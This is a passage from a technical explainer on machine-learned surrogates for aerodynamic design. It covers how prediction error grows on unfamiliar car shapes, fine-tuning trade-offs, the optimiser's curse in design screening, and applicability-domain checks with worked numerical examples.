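$R_S$ is the surrogate's average error on the original dataset, and $R_T$ is its average error on the new one. $W$ is the smallest average distance between new and original shapes over all ways of pairing them. $L$ is the most the expected error can change per unit of that distance. $\delta$ is the largest difference in expected error between the two simulation set-ups for the same shape.

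The proof uses an imaginary third dataset, made by simulating the original shapes with the new set-up. Moving from the original dataset to the imaginary one changes only the physics, so the average error changes by at most $\delta$. Moving from the imaginary dataset to the new one changes only the shapes, so the average error changes by at most $LW$. The total change is therefore at most $\delta + LW$.

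A small $W$ therefore guarantees nothing if $\delta$ is large. The formula separates the causes, but it can't be used to calculate how much each contributed, because Nerrise and colleagues did not measure $L$ or $\delta$. They did measure distances between shapes, by scaling each body to the same length, scattering 1,024 points over its surface, and averaging the distance from each point on one body to the nearest point on the other, in both directions. The typical DrivAerNet++ car was 0.020 body lengths from its nearest DrivAerML training car. DrivAerML's own validation cars were almost as far away, at 0.018.

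The measurement is too coarse to show that shape hardly changed and that physics caused nearly all the error. If $n$ points lie at random on a surface of area $A$, the average distance from a place on the surface to the nearest point is about $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{A/n}$. A box with the rough proportions of a car, 1 body length long, 0.4 wide and 0.3 high, has an area of 1.64, which gives a distance of 0.020 for 1,024 points. Two random samples from the *same* car would be about 0.02 body lengths apart. The measurement is fine enough to separate a car from a simplified block (AhmedML and WindsorML were at 0.036 and 0.034), but probably not a notchback from a fastback.

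Comparing the two vehicle studies gives better, though still rough, evidence. Transolver trained on DrivAerNet++ notchbacks had an error of 0.43 on the other two body styles from the same campaign. Transolver trained on DrivAerML notchbacks had an error of 1.02 on DrivAerNet++ cars. The second surrogate was trained on fewer cars, all variants of one body, which may explain some of the gap. The rest suggests that the change in simulation set-up is itself a large cause of error. Measuring $\delta$ directly would require simulating a few DrivAerML bodies again with the DrivAerNet++ settings.

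The carmaker in the running example avoids this problem because its reference evaluation uses the same settings as its training simulations. If it had bought a surrogate trained elsewhere, it would need to compare the two solvers on some familiar notchbacks before considering new shapes.

### A new saloon from the same solver

Even when the solver is unchanged, a car can fall outside the training data despite belonging to a vehicle type the data includes. In *Knowledge-Constrained Shape Optimization with a Mixture-of-Experts Neural Operator for High-Confidence Design*, Fan, Bin and colleagues (2026) trained a surrogate to predict drag for a people carrier, a sport utility vehicle and a saloon. In a mixture of experts, several smaller networks each specialise in part of the data, and another network sets the weight given to each. Each vehicle family consisted of 150 variants of a single body,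 made by deforming regions such as the bumper corners and the rear spoiler. The mean percentage error was 1.16% on 45 unseen variants of the same three bodies.

They then tested the surrogate on 15 variants of a second saloon, with different proportions and details. All the simulations used the same solver and speed. The mean percentage error rose to 14.88%, and $R^2$ fell to −18.42. The surrogate also ranked the cars poorly, which an equal error for every car would not have caused. It correctly predicted which of two cars had the lower drag for 60% of pairs, compared with 94% for the familiar families and 50% for guessing.

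Fan and colleagues next simulated more variants of the new saloon, added an expert for it, and trained the surrogate on the old simulations and 120 of the new ones. On the same 15 test cars, the error fell to 1.84%, $R^2$ rose to 0.95, and the surrogate ranked 92% of pairs correctly.

The published figures are hard to reconcile. The average error in the drag coefficient was 0.0406 before adaptation and 0.0057 after it. If these averages and the two $R^2$ values all describe the same 15 cars, at least one prediction made before adaptation must have been off by about 0.33, more than the whole drag coefficient of the undeformed saloon (0.27). An error that large is possible but unlikely, and a mistake in one of the $R^2$ values is a simpler explanation. The percentage errors and the rankings are safer evidence, and they support the same conclusion.

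The 15 test cars are variants of the same body that Fan and colleagues had just simulated 120 times, so they were in scope by the time of the test. The adaptation therefore doesn't show that the surrogate can handle new saloons in general, and a third saloon might well need its own simulations. At the 20 hours per simulation assumed in the running example, the 150 simulations that Fan and colleagues ran for training, tuning and testing would take 3,000 hours. That is far less than the 20,000 hours for all 1,000 shapes, but still substantial for a project at the concept stage.

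### Fine-tuning and what it overwrites

Fan and colleagues' remedy is a form of *fine-tuning*, in which developers continue training a trained model on a small number of new examples. The initial training is called *pretraining*. Fine-tuning is a natural response to an unfamiliar family of designs, and it reduces the error quickly. By fine-tuning Transolver on ten DrivAerNet++ simulations, Nerrise and colleagues reduced its pressure error on that dataset from 1.02 to 0.197.

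To find out how much the pretraining contributed, they also trained the same kind of network from scratch on the same ten simulations. Its error was 0.215, so most of the improvement had come from the ten new simulations. Across all five surrogates, four datasets, and predictions of pressure and friction, fine-tuning beat training from scratch in only 17 of 40 comparisons. Researchers call it *negative transfer* when a pretrained model ends up worse than one trained from scratch.

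The balance depends on how many new simulations are available. For another surrogate, AB-UPT, they varied the number on AhmedML and obtained these pressure errors:

| New simulations | Fine-tuned | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.653 | 0.882 |
| 4 | 0.299 | 0.325 |
| 10 | 0.173 | 0.126 |
| 20 | 0.108 | 0.054 |
| 40 | 0.084 | 0.058 |
| 150 | 0.067 | 0.066 |

On the AhmedML bodies, pretraining helped only with four or fewer new simulations, when the pretrained network and the one trained from scratch were both still inaccurate. With more simulations it made the predictions worse, and by 150 it made no difference. The bodies vary in only six shape parameters, which is probably why a network could learn them from so few examples. For real cars, pretraining helped for longer in at least one case. With 80 DrivAerNet++ simulations, the fine-tuned GeoTransolver had a drag error of 1.6%,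 against 2.8% when trained from scratch.

Fine-tuning also makes the surrogate less accurate on the cars it was first trained on. Fine-tuning on those 80 simulations raised GeoTransolver's drag error on its original DrivAerML cars from 0.8% to 12%. This happens because fine-tuning changes the same model parameters that were fitted to the original cars, and nothing in the new examples keeps those parameters near their old values. A carmaker that fine-tunes its notchback surrogate on fastbacks may therefore get less accurate predictions for notchbacks.

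To limit the loss of accuracy on old designs, developers can keep some old simulations in the training mix, a method called replay. Nerrise and colleagues propose a version called Georeplay, which favours old simulations whose shapes resemble the new ones and applies their corrections only when these agree in direction with the corrections from the new data. For Transolver adapted to ten DrivAerNet++ cars, Georeplay reduced the error on the old DrivAerML cars from 0.350 to 0.096 without making predictions for the new cars worse. Plain replay, which chooses old simulations at random, had a slightly lower error on the old cars (0.072) and a slightly higher one on the new cars (0.200 against 0.197). Most of the protection evidently comes from continuing to train on the old cars, which a company can't do if it licenses a surrogate without its training set.

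### Evidence from proteins and materials

Models outside airflow prediction also lose accuracy on cases unlike their training data. Drug designers, for example, use models that predict how a small molecule sits in a protein. In 2025, Škrinjar and colleagues published Runs N' Poses, a benchmark of about 2,600 protein-molecule structures that laboratories had released after the models' training data ended. These newer structures can still resemble the training data, because laboratories often study close relatives of known proteins with similar molecules. Škrinjar and colleagues therefore measured how similar each test case was to the training structures, and found that accuracy fell as similarity fell. The models did somewhat better with molecules that bind to many different proteins, such as cofactors, than with molecules that appeared in only one kind of binding site in the training data.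 An average over the whole benchmark would hide these differences in accuracy.

The best evidence that models can stay accurate outside their training data comes from materials research. Li and colleagues tested models on materials containing a chemical element that was left out of training. Such tests are usually counted as outside the training data, yet in one large database the group's best model remained accurate for 85% of the elements.

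This is a serious objection to any rule that treats every new category as unpredictable. An engineer who followed such a rule would run many unnecessary full simulations. In the vehicle results too, whether a category appeared in the training data was a poor guide to accuracy. Transolver predicted *DrivAerNet++* notchbacks nearly as well as usual without having been trained on any, while Fan and colleagues' surrogate was trained on one saloon and failed on another.

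The objection does not apply to designs that are far from the training data under every relevant description. The failures Li and colleagues found with hydrogen and oxygen compounds were severe, and an inexperienced user could not have foreseen them from the elements' names. Good average accuracy across many left-out groups also does not guarantee accuracy on any particular group. If the carmaker's tool fails on a new tail shape, as the models did on hydrogen compounds, its success with 85% of other shapes is little help in judging that design.

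### Whether larger datasets remove the limit

In much current work, developers pretrain one model on many kinds of geometry and flow, then adapt it to a particular task. *Cross-Domain Pretraining for Steady-State Neural CFD Surrogates* pretrained surrogates across different geometries, boundary conditions and levels of simulation detail. Nerrise and colleagues cite it as finding lower errors after fine-tuning than after training from scratch. This is consistent with their own results, because their surrogates had been pretrained on a very narrow range of shapes, all variants of a single notchback.

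Reported gains from pretraining also depend on which model the pretrained one is compared with. Nerrise and colleagues note that an earlier physics model, Poseidon, was compared with a different type of network trained from scratch, so its reported gain includes the benefit of a better network as well as that of pretraining. They instead compared the same network with and without pretraining, which gives a fairer measure.

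Training Transolver and GeoTransolver on all five vehicle datasets together lowered their pressure errors on DrivAerML by 12% and 13% respectively, compared with training on DrivAerML alone. On DrivAerNet++, the errors fell by 1% and 2%, and on the other three datasets the results changed by no more than 6% in either direction. The two datasets on which accuracy improved are both based on the same reference car, DrivAer, so training on related shapes seems to help even when the data come from different solvers.

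When they left one dataset out of the mixture and tested on it, however, the errors were 6 to 20 times those of a surrogate trained on that dataset, even though the other four covered different solvers, scales and body types. Five datasets are few compared with what language or image models train on, and hundreds might give better results. But this result is evidence that the variety in the car datasets now public is not enough on its own to make a surrogate general.

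So far, larger datasets have made surrogates reliable for the designs they include and for some similar ones, but not for all designs. Broad pretraining may also reduce the number of simulations an engineer needs to extend a surrogate to another family of designs. Conventional cars come in a limited number of body styles, and a future dataset may cover nearly all of them under one solver. But a larger dataset also makes users more confident in the tool as a whole, even for shapes unlike any of its millions of examples. Before relying on a broadly trained surrogate, the carmaker should ask the surrogate's developer for errors on a family of cars left out of training and simulated with the carmaker's own solver settings, because the size of the training set doesn't show how large those errors are.

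## Why searching for better designs leads out of scope

Engineers act on the predictions that look best, not on a random sample. A carmaker that uses a surrogate to screen 1,000 shapes, for example, takes forward the few with the lowest predicted drag. A shape can reach that shortlist because its drag is low or because the surrogate underestimates it, and the worst underestimates occur where the surrogate's errors are largest, as they can be on unfamiliar shapes. The average error on a test set therefore doesn't describe the error on the shortlisted designs.

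### The optimiser's curse

Decision analysts call this effect the *optimiser's curse*, after Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). It occurs even if the predictions are right on average. Suppose that $N$ designs all perform equally well, and that the prediction for each has an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. An engineer who picks the design with the best prediction is then picking the one with the most favourable error.

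To estimate the size of that lead, take errors measured in units of $\sigma$. The chance that one of them exceeds a level $t$ falls roughly as $e^{-t^2/2}$. The largest of $N$ errors usually lies near the level that only one of them can be expected to exceed, so

$$N e^{-t^2/2} \approx 1, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad t \approx \sqrt{2 \ln N}$$

The winner's expected error is therefore about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$. The formula is somewhat too high, but it gives the right rate of growth.

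| Number of designs | Expected error of the winner, in units of $\sigma$ | $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.86 | 5.26 |

Most of the damage comes early. Screening a million designs instead of a thousand increases the winner's expected error by only half.

The effect is weaker when the designs differ more in true value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give figures for three alternatives with evenly spaced true values. If the values are equal, the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If they are one standard deviation apart, the shortfall is 0.54 (the original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation mistake), and the best alternative is chosen 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the shortfall is 0.07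 and the best alternative is chosen 98% of the time. Candidate designs for the same car tend to be alike, so a concept-stage comparison is closer to the first case than the last.

### Screening 1,000 shapes

A shape's saving is how far its drag coefficient falls below the average of the carmaker's 1,000 candidates, in units of 0.001. Suppose the true savings have a standard deviation of 5 units and the surrogate's errors have a standard deviation of 3 units. Errors of that size average about 1% of a drag coefficient of 0.250, slightly better than Liu and colleagues achieved on saloons.

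A predicted saving is the sum of a true saving and an error. If the two are independent, their variances add, so the predicted savings have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5^2 + 3^2} = 5.8$. The best of 1,000 predictions lies 3.24 standard deviations above the average, so the winner's predicted saving is about 19 units. On average, the true saving makes up the same share of a high prediction as it does of the variance:

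$$\frac{5^2}{5^2+3^2} = 0.74$$

The winner's true saving is therefore about 14 units, and the other 5 are error.

The screening was still worthwhile. A shape chosen at random would save nothing on average, and the truly best of the 1,000 would save about 16 units. When the errors have the same spread for every shape, the curse inflates the predicted saving but does not make the winner a bad choice, so the carmaker would go wrong only if it planned on saving 19 units.

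Now suppose 50 of the 1,000 shapes are out of scope. Their true savings are like those of the others, but their errors have a standard deviation of 10 units.

| | 950 shapes in scope | 50 shapes out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the errors | 3 | 10 |
| Standard deviation of the predicted savings | 5.8 | 11.2 |
| Best predicted saving, on average | 18.8 | 25.1 |
| Share of it that is true | 74% | 20% |
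| True saving of that shape, on average | 13.8 | 5.0 |

The out-of-scope shape with the best prediction has a predicted saving of about 25 units but a true saving of about 5. In a numerical calculation, an out-of-scope shape wins the whole screening about 88% of the time. The winner's average true saving falls from 14 units to about 6, although 95% of the candidates are the same as before. The assumed errors are mild, averaging about 3% of the drag coefficient, whereas Fan and colleagues' surrogate was off by 15% on an unfamiliar saloon.

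The result depends on the errors being independent, but a surrogate may misjudge a whole family of shapes in the same direction. If all 50 shapes shared a single error, the search would select one of them only about a quarter of the time, because the surrogate would usually underrate the family or overrate it too little to change which design is selected. Real errors are probably somewhere between these two cases.

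One remedy is to reduce each prediction by the share that is likely to be error. Smith and Winkler did this with a hierarchical Bayesian analysis. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post looking back on their work, also describes a paper published a year later that uses this method. For the carmaker, the correction multiplies predictions in scope by 0.74 and those out of scope by 0.20. The two leading predictions then become 13.8 and 5.0, and the better shape has the higher one. But to make this correction, the engineers need to know which 50 shapes are out of scope and roughly how large the errors on them are, and a list of drag predictions alone includes neither.

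### Optimisers that follow a surrogate's gradients

In a screening, the stylists at least decide which shapes the surrogate evaluates. An optimiser creates its own. The usual method calculates the gradient, which is how the predicted performance changes with each number that describes the design, and then moves all the numbers a small step in the direction of fastest improvement:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \eta\,\nabla \hat f(x_k)$$

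Here $x_k$ is the design after $k$ steps, $\hat f$ is the predicted performance and $\eta$ is the step size. For drag, the sign is reversed. The optimiser repeats this step dozens or thousands of times.

A search for better designs is more exposed to error than a screening of 1,000 shapes because it can reach any design that the parameters can describe, and the surrogate's errors tend to grow as the search moves away from the training examples. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, explain that valid designs often occupy only a thin region of a high-dimensional space. Most directions lead out of that region, and if the surrogate overestimates performance somewhere outside it, the search will move there.

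In one of their test problems, Trabucco and colleagues had to choose 60 numbers describing the body of a simulated walking robot, given 25,009 examples. The best example scored 0.565, on a scale where higher is better. They trained an ordinary surrogate, followed its gradients and evaluated 128 of the resulting designs, the best of which scored only 0.293. For superconducting materials, the same method raised the score from 0.399 to 0.518. Following a surrogate's gradients therefore works sometimes, but an engineer cannot tell from the predictions alone whether it has.

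Seiler, Talabot and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this failure on cars in *Flow-Corrected Shape Optimization*. They described each car by 2,048 numbers, which a trained decoder turns into a three-dimensional shape, and predicted its drag with a surrogate trained on simulations of the same collection of 836 cars. When they optimised 100 test cars with ordinary gradient descent and several more elaborate methods, the bodies became too smooth, developed surface flaws and in some cases lost their wheels, which may well lower drag but makes the car unusable.

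To measure the drift, they calculated a distance between the features of the optimised cars and those of real ones, which is larger when the two groups look less alike. The designs resembled real cars less as the optimisation went further. For gradient descent, the distance on one such measure was 85 when the predicted drag had fallen by 10% and 106 when it had fallen by 30%.

Surrogate error explains only part of this. Seiler and colleagues also asked the optimisers to reduce the volume of chairs, which a program can calculate directly from the shape without a surrogate. Parts of the chairs disappeared. The objective was accurate but incomplete, because it rewarded using less material without requiring that a person could still sit on the chair. An engineer who gets a strange design from an optimisation should therefore check the requirements as well as the surrogate.

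### Generative models

Developers train a generative model to produce designs like those in its dataset, which appears to keep it within scope but can conflict with the aim of finding better designs. Felten and colleagues' standard measures for such models include this resemblance, how far a generated design's performance is from the best known, and how many designs break the problem's constraints. A model that reproduced its dataset perfectly would score well on resemblance, but it would give the engineer nothing better than the designs already there.

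To get a design better than the examples, the engineer has to ask for performance beyond theirs or steer the generation towards a better predicted score. Seiler and colleagues report that weak steering keeps the designs realistic but hardly improves them, while strong steering overrides what the model learned about valid shapes, so the designs degenerate as they do under gradient descent. The steering also usually relies on a surrogate, whose errors then affect the designs again.

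Seiler and colleagues' method separates lowering the drag from keeping the design realistic. It first takes several gradient steps towards lower drag. It then adds random noise to the numbers that describe the car, which blurs the flaws those steps introduced, and a generative model trained on real cars removes the noise. The method guides this model towards the drag value just reached so that the repair does not undo the improvement, and then repeats the cycle. At a 30% predicted drag reduction, the distance from real cars was 89, compared with 106 for gradient descent. Seiler and colleagues also report that flow simulations confirmed a reduction in drag.

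The repair requires extra computing in every cycle and can still leave small flaws. It also pulls each design back towards the kinds of car in the training set. This helps prevent missing wheels, but it would hinder a carmaker looking for a really new body shape.

### Novelty against predictability

*Is novelty predictable?* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2023) describes a conflict in protein design, and much of its argument applies to design in general. A designer who wants performance that no existing example has must consider designs away from the examples, where a learned model is least trustworthy. Trusting the model there is likely to produce rubbish, but a designer who stays with the examples will not find anything new.

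They distinguish between novelty in a protein's sequence (the order of its building blocks), in its structure and in its properties. The nearest equivalents for a car are a new shape, a new pattern of airflow and a new level of drag. The conflict concerns novelty in properties, and it is a matter of degree, since a protein that melts at a temperature one degree higher is only slightly novel.

The search also makes the usual statistical corrections difficult. If developers knew which designs they would have to predict, they could give more weight to the training examples that resemble them. But the designs depend on the model, which depends on the training data. Fannjiang and Listgarten suggest refitting the model repeatedly as the search moves. The model then relies mainly on the few relevant examples, so it effectively has less data.

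A surrogate may predict drag well for a car with an unfamiliar shape if the physics is familiar. For example, a notchback might have a long crease along its doors, unlike anything in the training set. If the air stays attached to the crease and leaves the body at the edge of the boot lid, as it does on the training cars, the surrogate has already learned most of what determines the drag. A shallow rear window with a long boot lid might look much more ordinary, but it can be a larger departure in physics because it can change where the air separates. The small loss of accuracy that Elrefaie and colleagues found on unseen notchbacks is consistent with this.

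A model may be able to predict a design's performance accurately even when that performance is better than anything in the training set. Suppose one car in the training set has an excellent nose, another has an excellent tail, and the two parts hardly affect each other. A car with both could have lower drag than any training example without involving any new airflow. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a similar pattern in proteins, where the effects of single changes usually dominate and interactions between several changes are relatively few.

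Developers can sometimes design a model to follow known physics beyond its training data. *NeuralFoil* (Sharpe and Hansman, 2025) describes a surrogate for aerofoil aerodynamics that works with the logarithms of the Reynolds number and the drag coefficient. Far from the data, its network still tends to extrapolate in a straight line, but a straight line between logarithms is a power law, which theory supports for both smooth and turbulent flow.

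The conflict is real, but it applies to designs whose performance depends on something the data and the built-in physics leave out. Distance in shape is only a rough guide to which designs these are. A search selects designs with favourable predictions, whether or not the physics involved is familiar. The surrogate may overrate or underrate an odd shape that a stylist draws for its looks, but an optimiser arrives at an odd shape because the surrogate predicts that it will perform well.

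Discarding every out-of-scope design would also be a mistake. In the screening example, the true savings of the unfamiliar shapes were like those of the rest. If they had a standard deviation of 10 units instead of 5, as they might if the stylists were trying something bold, the unfamiliar shape with the highest predicted saving would have a prediction of about 32 units and a true saving of about 16. That true saving is 2 units more than that of the in-scope shape with the highest prediction. Whether leaving the training data is worth the risk depends on how much the true savings of the designs outside it vary, and the carmaker cannot learn that from the surrogate.

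### Training a surrogate to be pessimistic

Trabucco and colleagues change the surrogate so that a search has less error to find. During training, they repeatedly start from known designs and run 50 gradient steps on the current model, just as an optimiser would. They then lower the predictions for the designs that this trial search reaches and raise those for the known designs. With $\hat f$ again standing for predicted performance, training minimises

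$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{mean squared error} + \alpha\left(\text{mean } \hat f \text{ after the trial search} - \text{mean } \hat f \text{ on the training designs}\right)$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the degree of pessimism. If it is too small, the surrogate still overestimates performance away from the data. If it is too large, the surrogate predicts poor performance for every design away from the data, and the search can't leave its starting point. The right value varies by problem, so Trabucco and colleagues limit the gap in the brackets and let the program adjust $\alpha$ to meet that limit.

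The pessimistic surrogate had a normalised average score of 0.985 on seven design problems, compared with 0.750 for gradient ascent on an ordinary surrogate and 0.852 for averaging several ordinary surrogates. It was the only method that beat the best training example on every problem with continuous variables. On a problem about short DNA sequences, however, it scored 0.945 and ordinary gradient ascent scored 0.977, so pessimism lowered the score where the ordinary surrogate was already good enough.

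Each of these scores is the true score of the best of 128 proposed designs, which an engineer could identify only by evaluating all 128. At 20 hours per simulation, that would take the carmaker 2,560 hours. For three of the seven problems, the benchmark's "true" score comes from a trained model, which may have weaknesses of its own. The theoretical guarantee, which depends on several assumptions, is only that the surrogate's predictions do not overestimate performance on average for designs that can be reached from the data in no more steps than the trial search used. A longer search can go beyond the region where training reduced overestimation.

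Developers can sometimes add pessimism by hand. Sharpe and Hansman recommend that a model for optimisation slightly overestimate drag where it is uncertain, to steer the search back towards reasonable designs. NeuralFoil does this near the speed of sound, where its simple formula usually overestimates the extra drag from shock waves. This is enough to turn an optimiser away from thick wings with strong shocks, though it is not accurate enough to predict a wing's drag at such speeds.

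### Penalties and constraints inside the search

Instead of changing the surrogate, engineers can change what the optimiser looks for. A *distance penalty* subtracts an amount from the predicted performance that grows with the distance from the training data:

$$\text{score} = \hat f(x) - \lambda\, d(x)$$

where $d(x)$ is the distance and $\lambda$ the price of each unit of it. The penalty is easy to add to an existing optimiser, but a search will still accept a large distance if the predicted gain is larger. In the screening example, a penalty of 5 units on each of the 50 unfamiliar shapes would leave their best score at about 20, still above the 18.8 of the best shape in scope. A penalty of 15 would usually prevent a false winner, but it would also exclude an unfamiliar shape with a genuine saving of 16 units unless the surrogate happened to overrate it. Seiler and colleagues found a similar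 weakness in a method that discourages unrealistic shapes without forbidding them. It came a close second to theirs on chairs described by the more complex of two shape models, but it over-smoothed the cars, where the surrogate's gradients are more complicated.

A *validity constraint* is stricter. The optimiser may accept a design only if some signal of the surrogate's reliability stays above a fixed limit, whatever the predicted gain. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (Affinita, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses one while designing the wing of a small glider together with its control. The surrogate, NeuralFoil, predicts the aerodynamic forces and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 with each prediction. Sharpe and Hansman trained this confidence to indicate whether XFoil, an established aerofoil program, would reach a solution for the same case.

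This problem is difficult because the flight conditions change with the wing. A glider that lands steeply meets the air at different angles from one that glides far. Applying the constraint to every possible condition would reject good wings because of conditions they never meet, while fixing a few conditions in advance might miss the ones that matter. Affinita and colleagues therefore recalculated the flight after every change to the wing and required a confidence of at least 0.6 at conditions near the resulting path.

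They tested the constraint by removing it from the short-landing task, in which a lower cost is better.

| | With the constraint | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost of the landing | 192 | 160 |
| NeuralFoil's confidence | 0.97 | nearly 0 |
| Median error against XFoil | 3.5% | 13%, where XFoil gave an answer |

Without the constraint, the predicted result was 17% better, but the wing was impossible to build because its upper surface crossed its lower one. XFoil failed to reach a solution at 92% of the conditions near the flight path, so the 13% error describes only the remaining 8%. An engineer who compared only the two predicted results would have chosen this wing.

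The comparison covers a single task, and its reference is XFoil, not a wind tunnel. The check is also related to the constraint, because NeuralFoil's confidence indicates where XFoil is likely to give an answer. XFoil is therefore expected to fail where the confidence is low, and high confidence does not establish that XFoil's answer matches real airflow. The crossed surfaces are stronger evidence, because anyone can see that they are wrong without trusting either program.

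The constraint takes almost no extra computing, because NeuralFoil returns the confidence with predictions that the optimiser needs anyway. Its main drawback is that it excludes some good designs, and how many depends on how widely the training examples range. NeuralFoil was trained on randomly generated aerofoils, which left plenty of room to improve the glider. Affinita and colleagues recalculated the flights with XFoil and found that optimising under the constraint had raised the average gliding distance from 24 to 60 metres. A carmaker whose training data covered only 500 variants of one notchback would gain much less from the same method, because the optimiser could find little except more variants of that car.

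All these remedies treat uncertainty as a reason to avoid a design. If engineers can run reference evaluations and retrain the surrogate between rounds, uncertainty can instead be a reason to test one. Fannjiang and Listgarten describe a common method, the upper confidence bound, which chooses what to measure next by *adding* a multiple of the uncertainty to the prediction. An uncertain design may perform very well, and if it doesn't, the measurement still improves the model where it was weak. For the carmaker, an unfamiliar shape with a predicted saving of 25 units is a poor choice for production but a good candidate for a 20-hour simulation.

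## Warning signals computed without new measurements

The carmaker cannot simulate all 1,000 shapes to find the ones its surrogate predicts poorly, so it needs a warning signal that takes far less computing than a simulation. Engineers can calculate such signals by comparing a new design with the training examples or by examining how the surrogate behaves on that design. Each signal depends on an assumption and often still looks normal when that assumption fails.

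### The applicability domain in chemistry

Regulators of chemicals have dealt with this problem for more than twenty years. They use structure-activity models, which predict a property such as toxicity from a molecule's features, to assess substances that no laboratory has tested. In November 2004, the member countries of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly high-income countries, agreed on five principles for judging these models. A model should have a clearly defined property to predict, an unambiguous algorithm, a defined domain of applicability, suitable measures of accuracy and, if possible, an explanation of the mechanism (OECD, 2004).

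Guidance from OECD (2007) explains the domain with a series of alcohols. Suppose chemists fit a line relating narcotic effect to molecular weight, using ethanol, propanol, butanol, hexanol and heptanol. Pentanol is in the domain because it belongs to the same series and its weight lies between those of butanol and hexanol. Methanol is lighter than every alcohol in the set and octanol is heavier, so both are outside it. Extending the line to them is risky because the way molecules cause harm can change with their size. In a series of aldehydes, it changes above ten carbon atoms, and the relation that holds for the shorter molecules breaks down.

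The guidance defines the domain as the range of structures and responses in which a model predicts "with a given reliability", so the boundary depends on how much error the user will tolerate. Widening the domain covers more chemicals but lets in more bad predictions. Most of the methods in the guidance, however, measure only how similar a chemical is to the training set, as a proxy for reliability. The guidance warns that a prediction can be wrong inside the domain or right outside it. The OECD's 2023 assessment framework therefore has regulators check whether a substance is in the domain and then, separately, whether the prediction is reliable.

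Developers do not always follow the principle. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models*, which covers models of chemicals that disrupt the thyroid system, found no explicitly defined domain for 32 models, about 37% of the total.

### Range checks and leverage

The range check described earlier is easy to run and shows which variable caused the alarm. But it misses the stylist's car, whose shallow rear window and long boot lid are each within the training range and new only in combination. It also raises false alarms. If 500 training cars and a new one come from the same process, the new car has a 2 in 501 chance of falling outside the training range on any given variable. With 16 independent variables, about 6% of ordinary new cars fail at least one check.

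*Leverage* takes account of combinations. It measures how far a design lies from the centre of the training data, and it counts a given distance as larger in directions in which the data vary little:

$$h(x) = x^T (X^T X)^{-1} x$$

Here $x$ is the list of the design's variables with a 1 in front, and $X$ is a table with one such list for each training design. With a single variable, the formula reduces to

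$$h(x) = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar x)^2}{\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2}$$

where $n$ is the number of training designs and $\bar x$ their average. The usual warning limit is $3p/n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters in a linear fit, one for each variable plus a constant. (Some papers, such as *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, count only the variables and write the same limit as $3(p+1)/n$.) The average leverage of the training designs is always $p/n$, so the limit is three times the average.

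Take ten training points at 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10. Their average is 5.5 and the squared differences from it add up to 82.5. The limit is 3 × 2 / 10 = 0.6. For a new point at 12,

$$h = 0.1 + \frac{6.5^2}{82.5} = 0.61$$

which is just over the limit. At 15, the leverage is about 1.19.

In a straight-line fit, if single measurements scatter around the true line with standard deviation $\sigma$, the height of the fitted line at $x$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{h}$, where $h$ is the leverage at $x$. At 15, the line is therefore slightly more uncertain than a single measurement. This holds only if the true relation is a straight line. For a neural network, leverage still describes where the design lies, but engineers can't convert it into an expected error.

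Leverage does flag the stylist's car. The limit for two variables and 500 cars is 9 / 500 = 0.018. If each car in the earlier table sits at the middle of its cell, the stylist's car has a leverage of 0.040. A car with the same boot lid and a window at 33° has a leverage of only 0.008, because long boot lids and steep windows often occur together in the training set.

Leverage does not detect a gap in the middle of the training data. If the ten training points lay at 1 to 5 and 16 to 20, a new point at 10.5 would have a leverage of 0.1, the lowest possible value, even though the nearest training point is 5.5 away.

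### Distance to the nearest examples

A nearest-neighbour distance reveals such holes. The program rescales the variables, so that millimetres and degrees count equally, and averages the distances from the new design to its $k$ closest training examples:

$$d_k(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \lVert x - x_{(j)} \rVert$$

Engineers still need a limit on how far a new point can be from the training data. *SIGMAP*, a tool that predicts how strongly molecules bind to a particular receptor, uses a limit calculated from its training set. Its developers measure the distance between every pair of training molecules and keep only the distances below the average. They set the limit at the mean of those shorter distances plus half their standard deviation. For training points at the whole numbers from 1 to 10, the limit is 2.3, so a new point at 12 is close enough because it is 2 away from the nearest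 training point, while a point at 13 is too far.

A single limit treats crowded and sparse regions of the training data alike. In *Defining a novel k-nearest neighbours approach to assess the applicability domain*, Sahigara, Ballabio and colleagues (2013) instead give each training example its own limit, based on how crowded its surroundings are.

A design's distance from the training data depends on which variables describe it. If the description of a car includes the position of its door handles, a car with unusual handles will seem as unfamiliar as one with an unusual tail, though the handles hardly affect drag. Engineers can weight the variables by importance, but they then estimate that importance from the training data, so a variable that hardly changed in training will get a low weight even if changing it would greatly affect the result.

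### Kernel density

Instead of measuring the distance to a few neighbours, engineers can estimate how densely the training examples fill the region around a new design. Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, do this by placing a small hump over every training example and adding the humps together. Each hump falls to exactly zero at a fixed distance, the bandwidth, which a program sets from the spacing of the data. They then compare the total at the new design with the highest total at any training example:

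$$d = 1 - \frac{\text{density at the new design}}{\text{highest density at a training example}}$$

A score of 0 means that the new design lies in the most crowded part of the training data, and a score of 1 means that no training example is within the bandwidth of the new design.

For the ten points, with a bandwidth of 2, the four methods give these results.

| New point | Range check | Leverage (limit 0.6) | Distance to nearest point (limit 2.3) | Density score |
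|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | inside | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | inside | 0.35 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 11 | outside | 0.47 | 1 | 0.70 |
| 12 | outside | 0.61 | 2 | 1 |
| 15 | outside | 1.19 | 5 | 1 |

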